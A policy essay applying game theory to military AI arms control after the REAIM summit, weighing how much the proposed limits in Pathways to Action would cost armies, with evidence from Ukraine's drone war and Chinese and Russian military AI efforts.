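AI makes it harder to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Software that recognises an incoming drone can also help pick out a target for an attack. A rival can't see whether a person approves each strike, though it has a better chance of judging a drone's range or counting launchers. Limits on visible equipment would therefore do more to ease a security dilemma than limits on how software behaves, but Pathways to Action consists almost entirely of recommendations about how states test, use and supervise their systems.

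Jervis also shows how an official can reason his way into an arms race by leaving out the option of mutual restraint. A 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, compared three cases: only Britain builds (T), only Russia builds (S), or both do (P). Building came out ahead. The memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither would build (R), which in Jervis's view strongly biased the analysis.

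Brekelmans did better than that, since he considered the missing case before dismissing it on the ground that adversaries would break any agreement. But saying such things in public can itself do harm. Jervis notes that in a stag hunt, a hunter who voices suspicion makes the others more afraid that he will leave his post, which makes them more likely to leave theirs. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) similarly denies that there is an AI arms race but warns that countries which believe in one may cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems. If governments are in a true prisoner's dilemma, a minister who tells Reuters so does no harm, because their expectations of each other don't change what they should do. In a stag hunt, the remark lowers q and makes restraint slightly less likely.

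The opposite mistake can be much worse. Jervis blames British policy in the 1930s partly on too much understanding, because British leaders believed Hitler had limited grievances and tried to reassure him. A Dutch minister thinking about Russia has good reason to remember that case.

### The argument about the AI race

Most of the debate since 2024 about which game fits AI concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and whether the United States and China should race to build something smarter than people. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a split among researchers. Some model the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Others, including Katzke and Futerman, and Young, call it a "trust dilemma", in effect a stag hunt, because racing raises the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the technology.

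*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends the prisoner's dilemma reading with an equation in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability times a "rivalry coefficient", ψ. A state that pauses alone to work on safety loses security immediately, while the danger from unsafe AI lies in the future, so every state cuts safety to the minimum.

The step about pausing alone is sound, but the equation doesn't by itself produce a dilemma. Suppose both states have a capability of 10 if they race and 5 if they slow down. If ψ is 1, each scores 0 either way. If ψ is 0.5, each scores 5 after racing and 2.5 after slowing down, so both prefer to race, which is a deadlock. Both gain security by slowing down together only when ψ is above 1. If ψ is 1 or less, the shared loss from racing has to come from safety, which the equation leaves out. So even if states care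 most about relative strength, it remains open whether they would want an agreement.

A more popular defence is that the winner takes everything. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes two people who make this argument, then disagrees with them. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a country a few months behind on AGI could be left behind permanently, which would make any arms control unstable. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so rivals have no chance to retaliate.

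The essay replies that this leaves out the chance of the winner losing control of its own AI, which would be a disaster for everyone. In its model, a state that races alone gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it doesn't. Racing against a rival that has paused is no longer worthwhile when the probability of losing control exceeds W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%, and above it the game becomes a stag hunt.

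This is the same switch as the one at c = 1 above, and again a state just past the threshold must be nearly certain that its rival will pause before pausing makes sense. With D nine times W and an 11% chance of losing control, the essay's payoffs imply that a state must be about 90% confident that the other side will pause. If the chance of losing control is 20%, the required confidence falls to about 44%. The essay shows that an agreement is possible in principle but concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part.

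Abraham and colleagues take neither side. In their model, the leader gets A, the follower gets B, and a country that holds back while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than the shared cost, and a stag hunt, which is a coordination game, if it is smaller. Most disagreement about the race is over these quantities. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the dividing line is a shared cost of 2.

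Several authors are more hopeful about restraint. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. But no state can choose *mutual* restraint on its own. Their conclusion holds only if the situation is a stag hunt in which both sides are confident enough of each other's restraint, or if there is some way to punish a breach. Their companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), accordingly considers limits that outsiders could verify and audit. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) says explicitly that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She thinks enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

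Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, call AI competition a stag hunt because AI is non-rivalrous (one country's use of a model doesn't stop another from using it) but excludable (an owner can shut others out). They show that countries gain more by cooperating than by working alone, but that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. To establish that the game is a stag hunt, they would also have to show that a country gains nothing by defecting while others cooperate.

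Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, leave a similar gap. They imagine a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. Someone with a huge head start might run, but two runners who start level should agree to call it off. This is a good argument that R is larger than P when rivals are close and dislike risk. It doesn't show that a runner would stop once the other had, and Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that each country would worry about the other racing in secret.

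### What carries over to battlefield systems

The strongest argument on each side of that debate mostly doesn't apply to the systems that REAIM covers. A targeting tool that fails may kill civilians or friendly troops, and in a crisis it may help start a war, but it won't take control of the world. Without that risk, the LessWrong model is again a prisoner's dilemma. But the prize is also smaller. An army whose drone software is six months behind is in trouble, but it can catch up, and in the meantime it has artillery, aircraft and allies. Both c and the temptation to refuse shrink, and we can't tell from the theory which shrinks more.

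The same goes for the claim that a state gains nothing by waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, the prospect of retaliation makes waiting safe, and the worse a nuclear war would be, the more a state would need to gain to justify striking first. In the AGI race there is no retaliation, so the size of the possible disaster doesn't affect when a state deploys. Battlefield AI is closer to the standoff, because a state attacked by an autonomous weapon can retaliate with any weapon it has.

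Some of the arguments also apply to armies. Armies fight each other, so relative strength matters to them at least as much as it does to AI companies. Tuinman, for example, wants a margin over adversaries. Babic and Wong's warning that mistrust can lead to reckless use of AI in conflicts applies directly, as does Wagman's condition about confidence.

Authors who write about weapons themselves tend to use Brekelmans's label, "prisoner's dilemma". The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026), by Mark Tsagas, quotes him with approval and adds that states are reluctant even to accept a definition of autonomous weapons, for fear that it could restrict their forces. Since a definition forbids nothing, its immediate effects can hardly explain this reluctance, and states that resist one are worried about the limits that might follow.

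The closest match to the minister's situation is a scenario in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test for AI models, in which the defence minister of a mid-sized state negotiates with a rival over autonomous weapons. The benchmark classes it as a prisoner's dilemma. (Of the two models whose answers it prints, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit.) The classification isn't evidence about real ministers, because the people who wrote the scenario chose its payoffs. But the benchmark also associates races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, a useful distinction for military AI.

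Testing, operator training and audit trails mostly help the army that adopts them. For limits like these, c may well be above 1, and possibly above 2, in which case an army should adopt them whatever the enemy does. Requiring a person to approve each strike is different when the enemy's machines react faster than people can. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, told Rodriguez in an interview that competitive pressure might force militaries to hand control to machines. The human approval requirement and a ban on autonomous weapons are the best candidates for a real prisoner's dilemma. Brekelmans applied the label to both kinds of limit, but it probably fits the ones governments have not yet agreed to discuss better than the ones under discussion in A Coruña.

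### More than two players

All of these games have two players, but 85 countries came to the summit. Cooperation in a stag hunt is harder with more players. When c = 1.5, a government needs to be 50% confident that its rival will hold back. Suppose it has two rivals, either of which could exploit its restraint. If it is 70% confident in each and their decisions are independent, the chance that both hold back is only 49%, so it should refuse. With three such rivals, it would need to be about 79% confident in each.

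A state's rivals also have other rivals. The Netherlands worries about Russia and China, while China's choice depends far more on the United States than on any European country. An agreement among willing states can therefore fail because one state stays out, even if that state threatens only some of the members. This gives some support to Brekelmans's remark in parliament that a text accepted only by a small progressive group achieves little.

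Allies make it less dangerous to be the only one who accepts limits. If their protection raises S from 0 to 0.25 in the stag hunt with c = 1.5, the confidence a government needs that its rival will also accept limits falls from a half to a third. If it raises S above 0.5, the government should accept limits whatever its rival does. The Netherlands belongs to an alliance that shares the burden of defence, so it bears only part of the harm if its restraint turns out to be a mistake. It is therefore less exposed than the minister's description suggests.

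But an ally that relies on this may be free-riding. It restricts its own weapons while other members protect it with unrestricted ones, and if every member did the same, none would have that protection. Jervis lists free-riding among the reasons why three coalitions against Napoleon collapsed. Adversaries may also take a small country's weapons into account. Jervis quotes Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Royal Navy, worrying that small states' warships could be "brought into the line against us". Russian planners can likewise count Dutch drones as part of NATO's.

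Size matters most in the repeated game. The threat to refuse limits forever works only if it hurts the cheater, and Dutch refusal alone would hardly hurt Russia. If it lowered Russia's payoff from 4 to 3.9, the formula would require δᵏ to be at least 1/0.1, or 10. Since δ is never more than 1, no amount of patience would make Russia comply. The threat has to come from a coalition large enough to push the cheater's payoff below what it would have had by complying.

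Babic and Wong believe that medium-sized powers can gain bargaining strength through unusual alignments, and the Dutch partnership with South Korea in REAIM attempts something like this. Through such groups, the Netherlands can try to increase other governments' confidence in each other or the penalty for a breach. But when it decides about its own army, it has to take Russian and Chinese behaviour more or less as given. Its choice then depends on two estimates, how likely its adversaries are to hold back and how large c is. If c is above 2 for a particular limit, the first estimate doesn't matter.

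## What the proposed limits would cost an army

Brekelmans's second premise is that a side loses security if it accepts limits that its opponent doesn't. Whether that is true depends on the limit. Some limits would help an army fight better, some would mainly take up staff time or expose secrets, and a few would rule out attacks it could use.

| Limit | In Pathways to Action? | What the army gains | What it pays |
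|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Yes, paragraph 15 | Fewer failures and less friendly fire | Delay, possibly at every software update |
| Operator training | Yes, paragraph 13 | Operators who notice when software is wrong | Instructors and hours |
| Clear chain of command | Yes, paragraph 20 | Someone with the authority to stop a faulty system | Very little |
| Legal review | Yes, paragraph 16 | Less risk of unlawful attacks | Lawyers' time |
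| Records and incident reports | Yes, paragraph 18 | Quicker discovery of faults | Staff time, and some risk of capture |
| Information sharing | Yes, paragraph 23, voluntary | Fewer misunderstandings with rivals | Possibly secrets |
| A person chooses every target | No | Fewer attacks on the wrong target | Attacks lost when the radio link fails or time is short |
| Ban on autonomous attacks on people | No | Less danger to its own troops and to civilians | Attacks on soldiers when no operator can see them |
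| Ban on all autonomous weapons | No | Little, unless others comply | The same, plus attacks on vehicles, radars and other equipment |

### Limits that make a force more reliable

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. Patriot's software was much simpler than today's AI, but the accident cost c in the payoff tables represents this kind of loss, which falls on the side that fields the system.

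Psychologists call the crews' mistake automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when it is wrong. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (2026), Brittain-Hale and Soldaat report that people in high-stakes settings accept 60 to 80 per cent of demonstrably wrong recommendations. They take the figure from other research and don't describe the experiments behind it, so it is only a rough guide. If it is about right, and a targeting system makes 10 mistakes in 100 recommendations, an officer who has to approve every recommendation will still let six to eight of the mistakes through.

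Training can reduce this, but a little training may be worse than none. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so soldiers may behave differently, but the result is still a concern for armies that train people fast. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, Ukrainian soldiers can learn to operate a drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, which may not be long enough to learn how the software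 fails.

A US strike on a school during the Iran war may be an example of the same problem. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports allegations that an algorithm identified the target from outdated data and that the people overseeing it missed the error. A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a potential war crime. But the strike killed no one on the American side, so for a government that faces no penalty for such deaths, the case for testing rests on accidents like Patriot's.

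Drones can also fail their own side in less dramatic ways. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, says Ukrainian jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones, a coordination problem that clearer command could reduce. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, which had been good enough for Iraq and Afghanistan, but Russian jamming defeated it in 2022, as Skydio had warned. The company's staff then made more than 30 visits to Ukraine while developing a replacement that could resist jamming.

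Both sides of the argument about testing can cite the X2. It met official requirements and still failed, so a long approval process doesn't guarantee a useful weapon. But a realistic test against jamming would have exposed the fault before Ukrainian soldiers had to. In paragraph 15 of Pathways to Action, the endorsing states recommend limiting each system to the uses it has been tested for. Under that rule, success in Afghanistan wouldn't have counted as evidence that the X2 was ready for Ukraine.

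Several speakers at the summit wanted faster procurement so that armies could keep up with AI. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) calls cutting the process too far "strategically futile", because procurement is partly meant to establish that equipment is fit for service. That judgment is too sweeping for a country at war. Ukrainian engineers have to keep retraining their target-recognition software as Russia changes its decoys and camouflage. If every new version needed months of certification, Ukrainian drones would always be flying with old software. A quick test against current jamming and decoys is still worthwhile, because an army that skips it discovers the faults in combat. Paragraph 15 allows for this, because it recommends requirements in proportion to the risks and benefits. An army therefore has good reason to test regardless of what its enemy does, although not always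 for as long as peacetime rules require.

### Limits that cost time, money or secrecy

Legal review puts an army at little disadvantage in combat, because lawyers can examine a type of weapon before the army buys it in quantity and don't have to examine every drone. Record-keeping also mostly takes staff time, but the enemy can recover the data from a drone that comes down behind its lines. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts examined the wreckage of a Russian drone whose computer was unencrypted. They could read its stored images of the terrain and see what kinds of targets it had been trained to attack. An army can avoid this by encrypting the records or keeping them with the operator.

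Sharing information safely is harder. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, so Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to stay ahead. Test results can be more useful to an enemy than the weapon itself, because an enemy who knew how the software distinguishes a tank from a decoy could build better decoys.

Paragraph 23 avoids most of this disadvantage, because a state could share the policies and review methods listed there without revealing how well any weapon works. The disadvantage would be much greater under an agreement that required rivals to show each other test data, and fear of exposing a weakness would then be a serious reason to refuse.

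### Why jamming and speed push towards autonomy

Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which an operator steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. CSIS's account of the problems with these drones shows how an army moves from remote control to autonomy in steps.

1. The operator loses the radio link. Russian forces place portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h needs 7 to 11 seconds to cross that distance, and those are the seconds in which the operator would make the last corrections. Hills and buildings can also cut the signal.
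2. Even a working link is slow. Video and commands can lag by two to three seconds, in which time a vehicle driving at 64 km/h moves 36 to 53 metres.
3. Software takes over the final approach. The operator picks the target on the screen from outside the jammer's range and locks on to it. A small computer on the drone then keeps the target in view and steers, so the attack can succeed without a link. Armies call this last-mile guidance.
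4. Sometimes the link fails before the operator has found a target. Long-range jammers cover much larger areas than portable ones. A drone cut off this early can attack only if its software selects the target too.

In the third step, a person still chooses the target. A drone that selects its own target after losing contact is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. The technical difference between the two may be small, because both can use the same cameras and recognition software. The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a module that recognises infantry, cars, trucks and tanks, locks on from a kilometre away and fits almost any attack drone. It is working on a version that finds and attacks targets without an operator.

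The need for speed also favors autonomy when there are more incoming drones than people to aim at them, or when a target appears too briefly for a video signal to reach an operator and a command to come back. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, the SIPRI researcher Alexander Blanchard lists other attractions, including greater reach and persistence and the possibility of making up for a shortage of soldiers with cheap, expendable machines.

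Both sides also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without radio. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, notes that countermeasures to these drones are already in development. A Ukrainian drone pilot called Bohdan told Euromaidan Press that he expected cable drones to become more common. His unit had tried AI targeting and found it "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with moving vehicles. A cable limits where a drone can fly, but where it works, the operator can stay in control until impact, so the army loses nothing under a rule requiring that control.

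### What Ukraine gains from AI guidance

According to CSIS, drones without autonomous navigation succeed around 10 to 20 per cent of the time, and drones with it succeed around 70 to 80 per cent of the time. CSIS also says that an attack often needs only one or two drones with autonomous navigation, compared with eight or nine without it. The two claims are consistent, since an army needs about eight attempts for each hit at a success rate of 12 per cent, and about 1.3 at 75 per cent.

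The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell these systems, so they may be too high. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without the software, so their gain is closer to a doubling. A hit means only that the drone lands within a "reasonable radius", so it may reach the tank and still miss the weak point in its armour.

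In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built or ordered that year. Use has grown since. In August 2026 Meduza reported that machine vision was in use at scale for the last stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says drones now make 95 per cent of battlefield strikes, according to Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, but that figure includes drones that people fly by hand. Dubovyk (2026), in *CIA Director*, quotes the agency's head, John Ratcliffe, saying that AI-guided Ukrainian drones have cut the average survival of Russian recruits on the battlefield to 20 to 30 minutes. Neither figure separates the effect of AI from what huge numbers of cheap drones would do without it.

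The 70 to 80 per cent figure applies when an operator confirms the target first, which is the most important fact about it for judging the minister's premise. An army can keep nearly all of that improvement while requiring a human choice before every strike. It would lose only the extra hits from drones that lose contact before the operator can choose a target. To estimate this loss, suppose an army sends out 100 drones and 30 of them lose contact that early. Suppose also that drones that lock on hit 75 per cent of the time, and that drones whose software chooses the target hit half as often.

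| How the army attacks | Hits per 100 drones |
|---|---|
| By hand throughout, with 15% success | 15 |
| A person chooses, software guides the final approach | 53 |
| The same, but software chooses for the 30 drones that lose contact early | 64 |

In this example the rule reduces the army's hits by 11 out of 64, or about 18 per cent. The army keeps more than three quarters of the gain over flying by hand. If heavier jamming made 60 drones lose contact early, the rule would reduce hits by 43 per cent. The loss rates and the software's accuracy are assumptions, and nobody has published good figures for either. A defence ministry would need those figures before it could say how much a human-choice rule lowers the number of hits.

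Ukraine formally has such a rule. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026, reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. Interceptors, the drones that bring down other drones, reach success rates as high as 95 per cent with AI assistance, so verification hasn't made AI useless even against flying targets. But the article also says Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, and it is hard to tell how much the prohibition covers.

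Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are also testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets themselves. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, claims that ten drones with no link to an operator attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years ago, hitting "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence that autonomous weapons have killed soldiers. He described the drones as killing everything they saw. A commander can use such a weapon only where there are no friendly troops, and can use it lawfully only where there are no civilians, so it is less useful militarily than its immunity to jamming would suggest.

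### Operation Spiderweb

People did most or all of the flying in Operation Spiderweb, the attack Brekelmans cited in his summit speech. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near four Russian air bases. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* says that operators outside Russia controlled them through the Russian mobile phone network. Open-source autopilot software kept the drones stable when the signal lagged. The SBU's head, Vasyl Maliuk, said each operator had a specific aircraft to attack and a model of the terrain to study beforehand, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

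How much AI helped with the drones' final approach is unclear. CSIS thinks the SBU probably trained recognition software on old Soviet bombers in a Ukrainian museum so that the drones could find weak points such as fuel tanks, but it knows of no public confirmation. CEPA, another Washington think tank, found "no direct evidence" of AI guidance in the last phase. Ukraine said that the drones used AI to find and hit their targets when they lost the signal, according to a *Business Insider* headline reproduced by the Institute for the Study of War. Even if that is right, a person had assigned the aircraft in advance, so a rule that people choose every target would not have prevented the operation.

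Spiderweb was so effective because of 18 months of smuggling and planning. Its 117 drones cost $600 to $1,000 each, or at most $117,000 in total, whereas CSIS estimates that a single A-50, one of the radar aircraft they attacked, costs $350 million. Ukraine says it hit more than 40 aircraft, while open-source estimates are 22 or more. On either count, the attack is good evidence that cheap drones can do enormous damage, but it does little to show that an army needs autonomous weapons to do it.

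### The case that limits cost lives

Ukraine's ordinary front line is a better example for defenders of autonomy. Russia has far more soldiers, and Ukrainian commanders told CSIS that their central aim is to replace people in direct combat with machines. If a rule requires an operator to approve each attack, a drone that reaches a Russian gun after losing its link can't strike, and the gun keeps firing. The drone's crew has to launch another and stay within range of Russian weapons for longer. Ukrainian soldiers die as a result, and the government that adopted the rule has to explain why. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) strongly criticize autonomous weapons in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, but they too accept that replacing soldiers with machines lowers an army's own casualties.

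A human-approval rule may also provide little real oversight. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is a "nonsensical argument", because operators face constant pressure to defer to the machine. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that the human in the loop is increasingly someone who presses a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing. If they are right, an army could give up seconds, and some attacks, for a check that lets most errors through. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) notes that some experts argue weapons without human involvement are safer, while the International Committee of the Red Cross vehemently opposes them.

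The pressure on operators to defer to software, though, is a reason to train them and give them time, and it counts against requiring human approval only where neither is possible. An operator who picks a target on a screen and locks on has also made more of a decision than an officer who approves a list that software has drawn up. Hoskins's objection therefore applies less to Ukraine's use of last-mile guidance than to targeting systems that recommend whom to attack.

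None of this is an argument against the limits in Pathways to Action. A Ukrainian commander could keep using last-mile guidance and still meet the document's standard of "appropriate" human involvement, and might even defend letting software choose targets in an area where only enemy vehicles move. The document's other measures, such as testing and training, are largely what a competent army would do for its own sake. Not every army does, as the experience of Patriot crews showed, but a government that declined to endorse the text can't plausibly say that testing and training would have made it lose a war.

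Governments also have more options than a complete ban or no rules. The choice between those two is the false choice in the title of Blanchard's article. He complains that diplomats argue about whether to negotiate a binding treaty when they could be comparing rules of different scope and strictness. He doesn't claim that rules never weaken an army, but these rules would do so to very different degrees. The Israeli Harpy, for example, searches for enemy radars and attacks them without further instructions. A ban on autonomous attacks against people would leave it in service, along with interceptors that hit only drones. Ukraine would lose much more from such a ban, because many of its targets are infantry, and more still from one that also covered vehicles.

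### Where the dilemma is real

A ban on autonomous weapons, or a rule that a person must choose every target, can create a real prisoner's dilemma. If two armies of similar size jam each other heavily, each would gain hits by being the only one to let software choose targets, and would lose ground by being the only one to refrain. Yet both could be better off if neither did it, because they would avoid attacks on the wrong people and clashes that start before anyone has decided to fight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that leaders may start wars more readily when few of their own soldiers will die. Brekelmans's second premise therefore holds for these limits, and the dilemma is sharper the more often drones lose contact before an operator can choose a target. There is hardly any dilemma where last-mile guidance or a cable solves that problem.

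Testing, training and clear command usually make an army stronger even if its rivals don't adopt them, so the premise that one-sided restraint is a disadvantage is mostly false for these measures. Legal review and record-keeping do burden an army, but too little to decide a government's policy. Sharing test data could create a real prisoner's dilemma if anyone proposed it.

Autonomy partly makes up for Ukraine's shortage of soldiers, so a ban that both sides obeyed could favour Russia, which has more of them. Ukraine might therefore prefer no ban at all. That would make its position a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and better inspections wouldn't resolve it. Russia has tested autonomous drones too, so it apparently doesn't expect to gain much from a ban either. Other countries that are short of soldiers could also prefer no ban, including some that endorsed Pathways to Action.

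## How fast Russia and China are moving

Brekelmans's fourth premise, "Russia and China are moving very fast", matters to his argument because a limit is more dangerous to accept if the other side is about to field something much better. He gave Reuters no examples. "Fast" could mean that a country is buying a lot, improving quickly from a low base, or already ahead. The two countries are also in very different positions. Russia is using AI in a war, largely with imported parts. China has an AI industry close behind the American one and armed forces that have not fought a war in decades.

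### What China's military is trying to buy

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests for bids, partly so that companies outside the traditional arms industry can compete. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They focused on command, intelligence and targeting.

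The PLA's requests included a system that could control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once over more than 200 miles. The PLA also wanted software to identify submarines by sonar, spot camouflaged soldiers and calculate the orbits of satellites, as well as a library of deepfake material drawing on sources in at least ten languages. Many of the requests target American strengths, especially submarines and satellites.

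The PLA is also in a hurry, since many of the requests allow only three to six months for the work. But the budgets are mostly small, and Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system. They think many of the projects are trials, and that the PLA may not expect much from any single one. (They saw only unclassified documents, so China could be building major AI weapons that never appear in public tenders.)

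Signed contracts are better evidence than requests. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards from the same two years, which went to 1,560 organisations. Only 338 of these, about a fifth, won more than one contract. That also looks like broad experimentation, although state-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties still lead. There were about three requests for every award, but that ratio doesn't show how many projects failed, because nobody has matched the two sets of documents and the PLA may not publish every award.

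Probasco and colleagues say the requests don't show whether anyone produced a usable system or whether the PLA adopted it. That caution can easily get lost when others retell the findings. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, cites CSET research on Chinese military procurement and describes the PLA as "racing ahead with attempts to automate nearly every aspect of warfare". The attempts are well documented, but requests for bids can't show that anyone is racing ahead.

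### Commercial models on military networks

In November 2026 the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a news agency report on the investigation, describes several military purchasing notices that name commercial language models.

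| Date of notice | Models named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Use on a military office network |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen | Development work for an "intelligent command information system" |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, MiniMax | Building software and AI agents on a network with no internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and help with clinical decisions |
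| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A training range for cyber operations, including "intelligent attack" |

All of these companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The PLA can therefore put a new commercial model on an isolated network soon after its release, without waiting for an arms company to build one. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek.

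Chinese models are improving quickly. According to the committees' chairmen, an American AI developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that nobody can safely assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. They want Washington to restrict Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but this is still the best evidence here that China is moving fast. It applies most directly to cyber operations, where a model can carry out much of the operation. A targeting system also needs sensors, communications and weapons that work together, which a better language model doesn't provide.

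The US Defense Department also reported that China's progress in language models had "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American models in 2024, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). The department's full *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) adds that a shortage of advanced AI chips held Chinese developers back that year. To get around the shortage, DeepSeek and its parent company stockpiled about 50,000 Nvidia chips, and Huawei used shell companies to obtain roughly two million chip components from Taiwan.

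The shortage affects the PLA too. Probasco and colleagues found requests for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. Reuters journalists found, in an investigation reprinted by BusinessWorld, that PLA-affiliated organisations were also seeking and using Huawei chips. Export controls have probably slowed Chinese military AI, but they haven't stopped it.

### Swarms, robot dogs and parades

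China showed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft at its military parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. In March 2026, state television broadcast the first full demonstration of Atlas, a system that launches a swarm of drones from a ground vehicle. China Military Online's August 2026 video *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* shows soldiers training with robot dogs and small drones.

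The video is evidence that at least some army units have this equipment, but it doesn't show how many have it or how much the machines do without an operator. The Department of Defense found that the systems Chinese companies were advertising in 2024 generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions. At the Zhuhai airshow that November, the AI features on display were either "aspirational" claims about the future or "modest" abilities for narrow tasks.

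Those findings are two years old and the field moves quickly, so Atlas may be a real advance on what the department saw. China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned company, wrote in September 2026 that China was moving from small demonstrations of swarms to systematic deployment. But Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, reports that CETC also warned readers not to be impressed by the sight of hundreds of drones flying together. CETC's criteria for a useful swarm include whether the swarm survives, understands its surroundings and plans well. A television demonstration can't show whether a swarm meets these criteria, because nobody is jamming the drones or shooting at them.

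### Russia's drones and borrowed chips

Evidence about Russian AI often comes from wreckage. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, said that a Russian attack drone called the V2U searches for and selects its own targets. The drone can navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, so it depends much less on signals that Ukraine could jam. Its computer was a Chinese board carrying a Jetson Orin, a small module that Nvidia sells for robots and smart cameras. Investigators had already found an older Jetson in the Lancet, another Russian attack drone. HUR has a reason to publicise foreign parts because it wants tighter sanctions, but a captured computer is much firmer evidence than a procurement tender or a military parade.

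In 2026 El País reported that a Russian drone guided entirely by AI had killed three Ukrainian civilians, but nobody has published a reliable count of how many Russian drones can choose their own targets. People still fly most of Russia's small drones, and Russia adopted fibre-optic control, which needs no AI, on a large scale before Ukraine did. Brekelmans would have been right to say that Russia adapts fast in drone warfare, but that isn't quite the same as moving fast in AI.

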